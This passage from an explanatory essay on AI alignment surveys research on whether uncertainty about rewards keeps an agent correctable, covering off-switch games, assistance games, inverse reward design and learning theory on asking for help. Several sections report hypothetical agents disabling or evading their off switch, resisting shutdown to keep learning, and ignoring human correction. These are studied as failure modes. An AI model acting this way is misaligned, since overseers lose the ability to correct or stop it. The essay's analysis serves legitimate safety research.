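An agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward has no such reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will behave the same way whether it considers a range of possible rewards or only their average. The off switch matters because a person's decision to press it is evidence about the reward. A robot that treated being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

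The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident or as the person becomes less reliable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The table below keeps the values of 10 and −50 and changes only the probability that the plan is good. The last column assumes that the person is equally likely to misjudge a good plan and a bad one.

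| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Value of asking | How often the person must be right for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 | 99.5% |

Disagreement is 60 in every row. An agent that asked whenever disagreement passed a threshold would treat the three cases alike, although the answer is worth a hundred times more in the first than in the last. If the delay and annoyance of a question amount to a loss of 1, asking is worthwhile only in the first case.

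Making the robot as unsure as possible does not fix this. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted had a stronger reason to wait but produced less value for people. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the problem may be worse for an agent that searches through millions of plans.

The theorem also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. It proves that the AI may do better by disabling its off switch, even if the person is perfectly rational, because the person may veto a plan when they lack a fact that the AI has. An AI can always defer to someone who is both rational and fully informed, but people are least likely to be fully informed about the strange plans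 that a strong search finds.

### Asking the questions that matter

Some experimental evidence favours deciding when to ask based on the value of information rather than on uncertainty. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had 22 people answer questions from a simulated car, such as whether it should slow down or change lanes to overtake. One program asked when the value of information was high enough, another when its estimate of how good its best action was became very uncertain, and a third at random.

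The program that used the value of information asked 8.2 questions on average. Among people who cared most about speed, it missed their preferred speed by 7.9%. The program that used uncertainty asked 10.3 questions and missed by 14.7%, which was worse than asking at random (11.3%). About 8.5 of its questions repeated the previous one. The study was small, and the programs had trained on speed and lane preferences much like those people expressed. It therefore did not test what happens when people want something the training did not cover.

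An agent can also be uncertain about people's preferences and never ask about them. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, where each question lowers its reward by 1. *Thompson sampling*, a popular method for such problems, picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. A question is never the best option in itself, because it only lowers the reward, so an agent using Thompson sampling never asks and keeps choosing among its other actions at random forever.

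Asking at fixed intervals also did badly, because the agent keeps incurring losses for answers it no longer needs. So did asking a lot at the start and then stopping, because the agent sometimes settles on the wrong action and never finds out. Jeon and Van Roy got good results from a method that weighs each option's expected loss against how much the agent would learn from it. With this method, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The Berkeley argument therefore needs the agent both to be uncertain and to use a decision rule that counts information as a benefit.

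### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent cannot calculate the value of asking a question without a probability for each hypothesis. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes a way to get these probabilities from the reward function the designer wrote. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of dirt and grass, so her reward function does not mention lava. A robot that took the function literally would treat lava as harmless.

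The proposed robot instead asks what Alice could have wanted, given the maps she was thinking of. It works as follows:

1. The robot finds out what behaviour Alice's reward produces on the training map.
2. For each candidate true reward, it calculates how good that behaviour would be. It assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that work well in training. The probability that she writes a given reward is proportional to exp(*βv*), where *v* is the true value of the resulting behaviour and *β* reflects how good a designer she is.
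3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn these figures into a probability for each candidate. Since the training map has no lava, candidates that differ only about lava explain Alice's reward equally well, and the robot cannot rule any of them out.
4. On a new map, it draws a sample of candidates and makes a *worst-case choice*, which means picking the plan whose lowest value under any of them is highest.

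The third step is hard to compute exactly because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so the paper uses approximations. One of them treats the behaviour from step 1 as if Alice had demonstrated it, and assumes more demonstrations when the robot thinks she is a better designer.

The cautious last step can change what the robot does. Suppose a path through lava is worth 5 plus the unknown value of the lava, and a detour is worth 3. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, a robot making a mean-value choice crosses it, because the lava is worth 0 on average. A robot making a worst-case choice compares −5 with 3 and takes the detour. Asking would be better than either. After an answer, the robot would cross for 5 or 15 in two cases out of three and take the detour in the other, averaging 7.7, which is 2.7 more than it would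 expect from crossing without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, which Alice had had no reason to use in her reward. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every training cell, but for lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass.

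Two harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted a linear reward function to the raw numbers from 1,000 sample cells, or trained a classifier to sort cells into the three terrains she knew about and assigned a reward to each predicted terrain.

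The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had indicators, and did about as well with the raw numbers. It did much better than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse with the classifier. For the literal robot, this was because there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make. It had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

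The experiment shows that an agent can detect a gap in its instructions that its designer never noticed, but the rewards were linear and the maps were small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the method cannot be expected to work unless one of the robot's candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would capture what Alice wants. They also noted that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined the method with such questions.

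### When averaging is enough

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* that an agent that chooses by mean value needs no extra caution if its hypotheses fully capture its uncertainty about values. By this standard, the robot in his example is right to stay on the left square for ever, although it assigns only a 50.1% probability to people wanting it there. Armstrong thought such behaviour alarms people because they know things about their own values that the robot's hypotheses leave out, such as diminishing returns.

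Diminishing returns bring the robot back to both squares repeatedly, however lopsided its beliefs, as long as it gives each hypothesis some probability. But the beliefs have a huge effect on how soon it tries the less likely square, so diminishing returns give a hypothesis almost no protection unless the agent takes it seriously. In Armstrong's version, the next turn on a square after *n* turns there is worth 1/(1 + log *n*) instead of 1. If we ignore walking time, the robot with 50.1% and 49.9% has a reason to try the right square almost at once. With 99% and 1%, another turn on the left would be worth more than a first turn on the right until the robot had spent about 10^42 turns on the left.

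This matters because Armstrong expected the right hypothesis to look unlikely. Human values are complicated, so a learning method that prefers simple rules will give them a low probability or leave them out. He considered this the hardest of his conditions to satisfy.

The hypotheses must also use comparable scales. Otherwise, one with a probability of 1% can outweigh all the others just because its numbers are a hundred times larger. The same problem affects uncertainty about how fast returns diminish. If one hypothesis values 10,000 units of something at their square root, 100, and another at their natural logarithm, 9.2, the average mostly follows the first. Armstrong proposed rescaling the hypotheses, though he admitted that every standard way of doing so introduces some distortion.

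Alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that the analysis applies only to an agent that cannot learn more about its reward. If it can, maximizing the current average is nearly always worse than finding out, and Armstrong agreed. Under the original rewards, a robot that could ask which square people want it on would gain 0.499 per turn, or 499 over 1,000 turns from a single answer. If it cannot ask, its hypotheses disagree just as much, but the disagreement gives it no reason to act differently.

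### Plans on which the agent is wrongly confident

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the agent can have errors it does not know about. Arbital's page on Goodhart's curse distinguishes people's true values *V*, the target *T* that the designers formally gave the agent, and the agent's current estimate *U* of that target. The agent can be unsure how far *U* is from *T*, but people care how far *U* is from *V*. Its caution protects them only where its uncertainty about *T* is a good guide to the distance between *U* and *V*, and a wide search will tend to find plans for which that uncertainty is a poor guide.

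Suppose a cautious agent scores each plan by its estimated value minus twice its estimated uncertainty. An ordinary plan with a value of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 8. A strange plan with a value of 100 and an uncertainty of 200 scores −300, so the agent rejects it. But if the agent mistakenly puts the uncertainty at 5, the strange plan scores 90 and the agent chooses it, even if it judged its uncertainty correctly for every other plan. According to Arbital, Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse has the same weakness, because it relies on accurate estimates of how noisy each measurement is.

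The agent may also be unsure about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is not certain which colour that is. This uncertainty gives it a good reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

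*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is right. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function and learn from the person's advice. In the tenth, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot thinks the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is also uncertain and also learns from the person's advice, but it takes the risky route whatever the person says, because both values are higher than 1.

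This robot loses 50 in one game out of twenty, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the working robots can make up. Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers force the robot to obey, people can get an average of 0.9 with a simple policy, but the average is negative again if the robot can find a way around the switch. Carey argued that the Berkeley theorems guarantee an agent's obedience only if the agent is uncertain about everything that might matter.

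*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a related negative result about agents that simply maximize expected reward under their beliefs. In its model, shutting down is worth 0, while some states that people consider catastrophic have a reward slightly above 0. An agent in one of these states prefers to keep running, even if it is unsure which of them it is in, because they all have rewards above 0.

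Work on assistance games has a better answer when the right hypothesis is on the agent's list but looks unlikely. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Suppose the person wants shape A, for which the next block must go at the side. The robot thinks they may want shape B, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot assumes that people place blocks only to build the shape they want, it will expect a side placement with probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If it initially gives A a probability of 30%, seeing the person put a block at the side will raise this to only 46%, and the robot will go on to build B. Putting a block on top would only convince it that B was right. If the robot is more than two-thirds sure of B before the person moves, nothing the person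 does can stop it from finishing the wrong shape.

Their remedy is a robot that expects people to choose actions partly to reveal their goals. Someone who wanted B would do better to put the block on top, since that rules out A. The robot can therefore take a side placement as a strong sign of A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in a certain class of games, such a robot can identify the goal from a single action, whatever its starting probabilities. But the remedy cannot help someone who wants a shape that the robot has never considered.

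Other recent models also leave that case out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for people who differ in their tastes and in how reliably they choose, but assumes that these possibilities are common knowledge between the person and the robot. *Human Control* (2023) reviewed earlier proposals and found that assistance-game agents may ignore instructions if the person is less rational or the agent's prior is inaccurate. At the time, nobody had devised an algorithm that gave a system reason to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

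### What happens when the agent has finished learning

Even an agent that starts out properly uncertain will become less uncertain as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent with three hypotheses about its true goal. After it begins to act on one of them, it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that one of the other two must be right.

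Suppose the agent could achieve 100 under either of the two remaining hypotheses, but only by getting 0 under the other, and no compromise does better on average. If it guesses, it can expect 50. If it shuts down, people will pursue their own goals less skilfully but in the right direction, and achieve 60. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing, but the agent can do better still by avoiding shutdown, watching people until it knows which hypothesis is right, and then achieving 100.

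"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges the same difficulty. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide. Arbital adds that an intelligent agent would foresee this and might resist correction long before it had finished learning.

In the example, this benefits people, who get 100 instead of 60, provided that their true values are among the agent's hypotheses. The danger arises when the target itself is wrong. Arbital gives a hypothetical case in which designers define human values in terms of human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people shout at it to stop. An advanced AI scans a brain, works out exactly what the definition implies, and finds that it should feed people heroin. It is no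 longer uncertain about *T*, so it learns nothing from the shouting. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

If designers try to keep the agent uncertain for ever by ensuring that nothing people do can reduce its uncertainty, it has no reason to listen to people and will act on the average of its hypotheses as though that were a fixed goal. If people's behaviour does reduce its uncertainty, the agent can study that behaviour until it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky wanted an agent that could believe its own reasoning about its target would go wrong however much evidence it considered. The Arbital page suggests some decision theory that might be relevant, but contains no design.

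*Updated deference is not a strong argument*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, replies that this problem should not count heavily against building uncertain agents, though it does not claim that the approach will work. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano took the key point to be that uncertainty alone does not keep an agent correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think that such a procedure is very difficult to design, and they had hoped that a correctable agent would spare them from needing one.

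The two sides seem to largely agree about what an uncertain agent would do, but differ over whether anyone can give it a target that is ultimately right. Uncertainty can give people time while the agent is still learning, which is valuable if they use it to find mistakes in the target. But it cannot reveal a mistake that all of the agent's hypotheses share.

### Caution that stops the agent from acting

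The obvious response is to make the agent more cautious and give it a set of hypotheses broad enough to include something close to people's true values. Arbital raises the concern that an agent cautious enough never to underestimate its errors might never act. Suppose an agent carries out a plan only if the plan beats doing nothing under every hypothesis. If a typical plan has a 95% chance of passing this test under each hypothesis, independently of the others, about 60% of plans will pass with ten hypotheses, but only 0.6% will pass with a hundred. Real hypotheses overlap heavily, so the decline would be slower, but adding a hypothesis can never make such an agent more willing to act.

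The result depends on what the agent compares its plans with. In their Lavaland experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing plans by their worst case makes little sense without a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which plan looks safest. If the reference is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when its hypotheses differ widely. They got the best results by comparing each path with the average behaviour on the training map, which led the robot to favour familiar behaviour when in doubt. They recognized that this probably worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar path was usually available.

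Arbital also predicts that designers will lose patience with an agent that hesitates too much. They may switch off its caution in cases that seem safe, and a strong search would then look for flaws in their definition of "safe".

Even with the right hypotheses, working out how best to help is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The person sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this setting. In the long run, these methods achieve at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the value of the best joint strategy. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

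*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest practical test so far. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed or broke early in training were wrong and it lost a point for each mistake. This is a kind of paralysis, although it came from a noisy training signal rather than from deliberately weighing hypotheses.

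AssistanceZero avoids the problem by learning to predict the player's goal and planning with those predictions. In simulations, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

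An assistant can therefore be very unsure of the overall goal and still do useful work, such as digging a foundation, which requires little knowledge of the finished house. But every goal in the game was a house, and the score counted exactly what the player was trying to build. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant whose idea of a good house left out something the player wanted.

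## The reply that a limited number of questions is enough

Even if a strong search keeps leading to ambiguous plans, the agent may not have to keep asking questions, because each answer rules out some of the hypotheses that disagree. In the two-feature example, a plan is worth *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y* for some unknown *w*, so the corner plan (*r*, 0) is worth *wr*. If someone told the agent that value exactly, it could work out *w* and would never again find a plan ambiguous, however hard it searched.

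The answers need not be exact, as long as people can say which of two plans they prefer. Every hypothesis gives the plan (*c*, *c*) the value *c*, so anyone who prefers (1, 0) to it must have a *w* above *c*. If the agent sets *c* to the middle of the remaining range each time, each question halves that range, and ten questions narrow *w* to a range of about 0.001. No question needs to be about an extreme plan. Disagreement about the corner plan equals *r* times the width of the range, so an agent that doubles its power needs only one more question to keep disagreement below the same threshold.

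This works because a single unknown number determines the value of every plan. If the hypotheses link plans less tightly, an answer about one plan reveals less about the others, and the agent needs more answers.

### Answering only when the surviving hypotheses agree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that must never give a wrong answer but may admit that they don't know. In their framework, KWIK, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose each one. The learner either predicts the right value or asks for it, and the aim is to ask few questions in total. The guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, including one produced by the agent's own search.

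The simplest general method works for a finite list of hypotheses and exact answers:

1. The agent keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far.
2. When a new plan comes up, it calculates the value that each hypothesis on the list gives the plan.
3. If they all give the same value, the agent uses that value and does not ask.
4. If they differ, it asks, and then strikes out every hypothesis that gave a wrong value.

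If the correct hypothesis starts on the list, the agent never removes it, so any value on which all the remaining hypotheses agree must be right. The agent asks only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so each answer removes at least one wrong hypothesis. With |*H*| hypotheses, the agent can therefore ask at most |*H*| − 1 questions before only the correct one remains.

Li and colleagues described a bar with *n* regulars. One starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to pick the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 379 answers.

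The list can also be infinite. Suppose *d* numbers describe each plan, and its value is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In another of the paper's examples, an agent travels repeatedly through a small road network, and the true weights are 1, 2 and 0. On its first trip it learns that a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are. The agent can't calculate the cost of (0, 0, 1) from these roads, so it has to find out. After that, it can calculate the cost of any road. A learner that picked weights to fit the first trip might have chosen 1, 1 and 1. It would then have stayed forever on a route that costs 13, because it would have estimated the cost of the best route as 14 when it is actually 12.

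In general, the agent asks only about plans whose descriptions it cannot build by adding and subtracting multiples of earlier ones. If the descriptions have *d* dimensions, it can ask at most *d* such questions, and exact answers to them determine the value of every plan, including the most extreme. If human values were a weighted sum of 100 known features, 100 questions would be enough.

The agent must ask many more questions when the answers are noisy. Suppose people answer yes or no somewhat inconsistently, and the agent wants to estimate how often they would approve a plan. To be within ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers about that plan. That is 185 answers for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 for an error of 0.01. For noisy weighted sums of *d* features, the bound in the KWIK paper is about *d*³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms, or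 ten million for ten features and an error of 0.1.

In *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a survey of learners that may decline to answer, Balsubramani (2015) points out that a bound of about *d*/ε² holds if the inputs do not depend on what the learner does. In the same example, that is only a thousand questions. A planner cannot rely on this smaller bound, because each answer changes which plan it considers next. Both figures are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer answers.

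### Questions that remove one hypothesis at a time

A strong search can lead an agent to ask questions in nearly the worst order. Suppose a drug has a safe limit between 0 and 999,999 units, and an agent believes that larger safe doses work better. It first proposes 999,999 units. If people say this is too much, the agent has ruled out only one of a million possible limits. It then proposes 999,998 units and continues down one unit at a time, so if the true limit is low, it may ask hundreds of thousands of questions. If it had started at 500,000 units and kept halving the remaining range, it would have needed only 20.

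An agent should therefore ask the question that best divides its hypotheses, which may not be a question about the plan it currently ranks highest. A KWIK learner can't do this, because it can ask only about the input it is given. An agent that writes its own questions can do much better, if people can answer them.

Sometimes choosing questions carefully does not reduce the number needed. Suppose there are *N* kinds of plan, and people may have forbidden any of them independently of the rest. There are 2^*N* hypotheses, so the bound of |*H*| − 1 questions is too large to be useful, but the agent can remember each answer and ask at most *N*. If it needs to know about every kind, it must ask all *N*, even if *N* is a million, because the answer about one kind gives no information about the others.

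An agent that needs only one acceptable plan can stop asking questions as soon as people allow one. If people would forbid half the kinds of plan at the top of its list, it needs two questions on average. If they would forbid 99% of them, it needs about a hundred, and it may have to start again for its next task. An agent that chooses questions by the value of information would also skip those about kinds of plan that offer little advantage over one people have already approved.

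Tolerating a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose that at most one of the *N* kinds is forbidden. An agent that must never be wrong may still have to ask about nearly all of them, but an agent that may be wrong once never has to ask, because it can assume that every kind is allowed until it finds the exception. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum proved a similar result for any finite list of hypotheses about yes-or-no questions. If the learner may make *k* mistakes and finds out the right answer after every prediction, it has to ask at most (*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)) times, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses.

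For a million hypotheses, that is about 126 questions if the learner is allowed three mistakes and 60 if it is allowed five. If it is allowed 20, it never has to ask, because it can follow the majority of the surviving hypotheses, and each mistake then removes at least half of them. Allowing mistakes to reduce the number of questions is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. But the exception the agent finds by trial might be the animatronic puppets from Soares's example, where even one mistake is too many.

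### Measuring how far one answer reaches

Li and colleagues knew of no single number that gives the KWIK bound for every set of hypotheses. Other researchers have proposed numbers for related problems, which differ in whether the inputs come from a fixed source or the learner can influence them.

Steve Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* assumes a fixed source of inputs. For a given ρ, an input is disputed if at least one hypothesis that is wrong on at most a share ρ of inputs is wrong about it. The coefficient is the largest value, over all ρ, of the share of disputed inputs divided by ρ. For the drug with an unknown safe limit, if all doses are equally common, a hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of doses must set the limit too high or too low by that 1%. Such hypotheses can be wrong only about the 1% of doses on each side of the true limit, or 2% in total, so the coefficient is 2. For *N*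 equally common kinds of plan, a hypothesis can be wrong about any single kind while being right about the others. Each of these hypotheses is wrong on only 1/*N* of plans, but for every plan there is one that is wrong about it, so the coefficient is *N*.

When the coefficient is small, hypotheses that are right about nearly all inputs from the fixed source also agree with each other about nearly all of those inputs, so the learner rarely has to ask. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford similarly proved in *Agnostic Active Learning* that their method can learn from very few labels even when the labels are noisy, but they assumed independent samples from one distribution. Neither guarantee covers a planner whose search mostly selects plans that are rare in the distribution it assumes.

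The *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced, allows the inputs to come in any order. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, describe it informally as the length of the longest sequence of points, chosen by an opponent, that a learner must see before it can predict the value of any other point. In their version, the exact definition uses a correct hypothesis *f*\* and a tolerance ε. A sequence of plans *x*₁, *x*₂, … counts if, for each plan *x*ᵢ, some hypothesis *f*ᵢ satisfies two conditions:

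- It differs from *f*\* by more than ε on *x*ᵢ.
- The squares of its differences from *f*\* on all the earlier plans add up to at most ε².

At each step in such a sequence, a hypothesis that looked fine on every earlier plan can still be badly wrong about the next one. The dimension is the length of the longest such sequence for any tolerance of at least ε. It can't exceed the number of plans or |*H*| − 1. For weighted sums it is roughly *d*. In the two-feature example, it rises by only about two each time the agent's power doubles. For the drug with a million possible limits, it is 999,999, because an opponent can offer the doses in the same unhelpful order as the search did.

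The dimension can also grow exponentially with the number of features, even for very simple neural networks. Li, Foster and colleagues proved this for models that use the ReLU, a common building block whose output is zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in proportion. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that this happens even with a single neuron.

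Suppose each plan is described by a direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and each hypothesis gives every plan the value 0, except for plans close to one direction, whose values fall as low as −½. A single neuron can represent such a hypothesis. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for more than 10^27 of these directions, spaced widely enough that each hypothesis gives 0 to every direction but its own. If every plan is in fact harmless, an agent that asks about one direction learns nothing about the rest. It is in the same position as an agent with 10^27 kinds of plan, each of which people may have forbidden independently of the others.

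This worst case is often misleading. The same textbook calls the eluder dimension "overly pessimistic" because a different algorithm does better on the single-neuron problem. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives a method for rewards that come from a one-layer ReLU network. The method's total loss, compared with always making the best choice, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. In the example with 10^27 directions, an agent that wants one harmless plan can keep using any plan that people have approved, without ever finding the bad direction. It would have to look further only if it had a reason to keep trying new plans, and an agent that searches for improvements usually has one.

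The logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is a milder case. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that its eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the allowed size *S* of the weights. The growth they proved is slow, since *S* must rise by 4,300 for the exponential factor to increase from 1 to about 2.7. If the learner considers only hypotheses close to the correct one, the dimension is roughly proportional to the number of features. But the learner first has to get close, and under their bound, it could lose an amount of order *e*^*S* before it does, or about 22,000 when *S* is 10. That loss becomes negligible over enough rounds if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

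### When mistakes are irreparable

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped the assumption that an agent can make up for its mistakes. Their agent faces a sequence of *T* inputs. For each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

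The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its probability of getting through all *T* steps safely. Most learning theory uses the sum or the average, which can hide a serious risk. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a high average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is less than 0.01%. Plaut and colleagues define *regret* as the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's. They wanted both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as *T* grows.

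The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to inputs it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assumed *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in situation *x* but takes the mentor's action for *x*′, its payoff is within *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ of what the mentor's action for *x* would give. The term ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and *L* is a constant.

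Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions approaches zero has a regret that approaches 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. Each has its own safe action, which the agent can learn only by asking about an input in that section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization allows. Suppose *L* = 1, there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps.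 Each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

These sections are the independent kinds of plan described earlier, except that neighbouring kinds now share a boundary. The agent in this example fails because it keeps making small mistakes, none of them very dangerous on its own. The proof also requires the number of sections to grow with *T*. If there were always 10,000 sections, an agent could eventually ask about each of them and then stop asking.

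The positive result rules out this growth by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. It is 1 for a safe dose limit and *N* for *N* kinds of plan that people may forbid independently. Another measure is the *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time. For a finite class, it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies. It is infinite for a safe limit that can be any number between 0 and 1, because the opponent can always pick another dose inside the remaining range.

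The agent in the positive result does two things:

1. It keeps a weight for each of a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. It asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and reduces the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
2. Before taking the action that this procedure recommends, it looks for an earlier question about a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If there isn't one close enough, it asks.

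The first part makes mistakes rare, and the second keeps the harm from each one small, since local generalization limits the harm an action can do near an input where the mentor chose it. If a single number describes each input and there are a million steps, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and also whenever the nearest suitable earlier question is more than 0.0001 away.

Plaut and colleagues proved that the regret and the rate of questions then approach zero if either the Littlestone dimension is finite, or the VC dimension is finite and the inputs satisfy a condition called smoothness. The agent doesn't need to know *L* or the payoffs. But some assumption like local generalization is necessary. Without it, any mistake might be fatal, and no agent can reliably avoid all mistakes while its rate of questions approaches zero, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

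### Environments that the agent can permanently change

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to survive, and its regret compares it with the mentor on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that their actions may change permanently. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own cannot tell which is which, and it may be unable to undo its choice after trying one.

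Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by resetting the agent regularly or by comparing its performance only with the best it could still achieve from where it ended up. By the second standard, an agent stuck in the bad state counts as performing perfectly. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when each follows its own path from the same start.

The proof first converts a learner that sees the right action at every step into one that sees it only at random steps. It then adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The agent can fall short by ending up in worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches, and the guarantee limits both. Over *T* steps, the total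 shortfall is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on irreparable damage. If that bound approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per step.

This result is substantial because it shows that an agent can become both competent and nearly self-sufficient in a world with no second chances. The agent's class of policies must contain the mentor's policy, but the mentor doesn't have to be the best possible. However, the number of questions is proportional to a power of *T* whose exponent gets very close to 1 as *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, grows. The table shows the share of a million steps on which the two papers' bounds would allow a question, ignoring constants, logarithms and the richness of the policy class.

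| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound | Steps before the 2025 bound falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10^404 |

These are upper bounds, and an agent would ask fewer questions if the situations it met were mostly alike. The bounds are high because the agent may have to ask about points spread throughout an *n*-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues acknowledged that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. They suggested that collecting a set of examples beforehand could greatly reduce that number.

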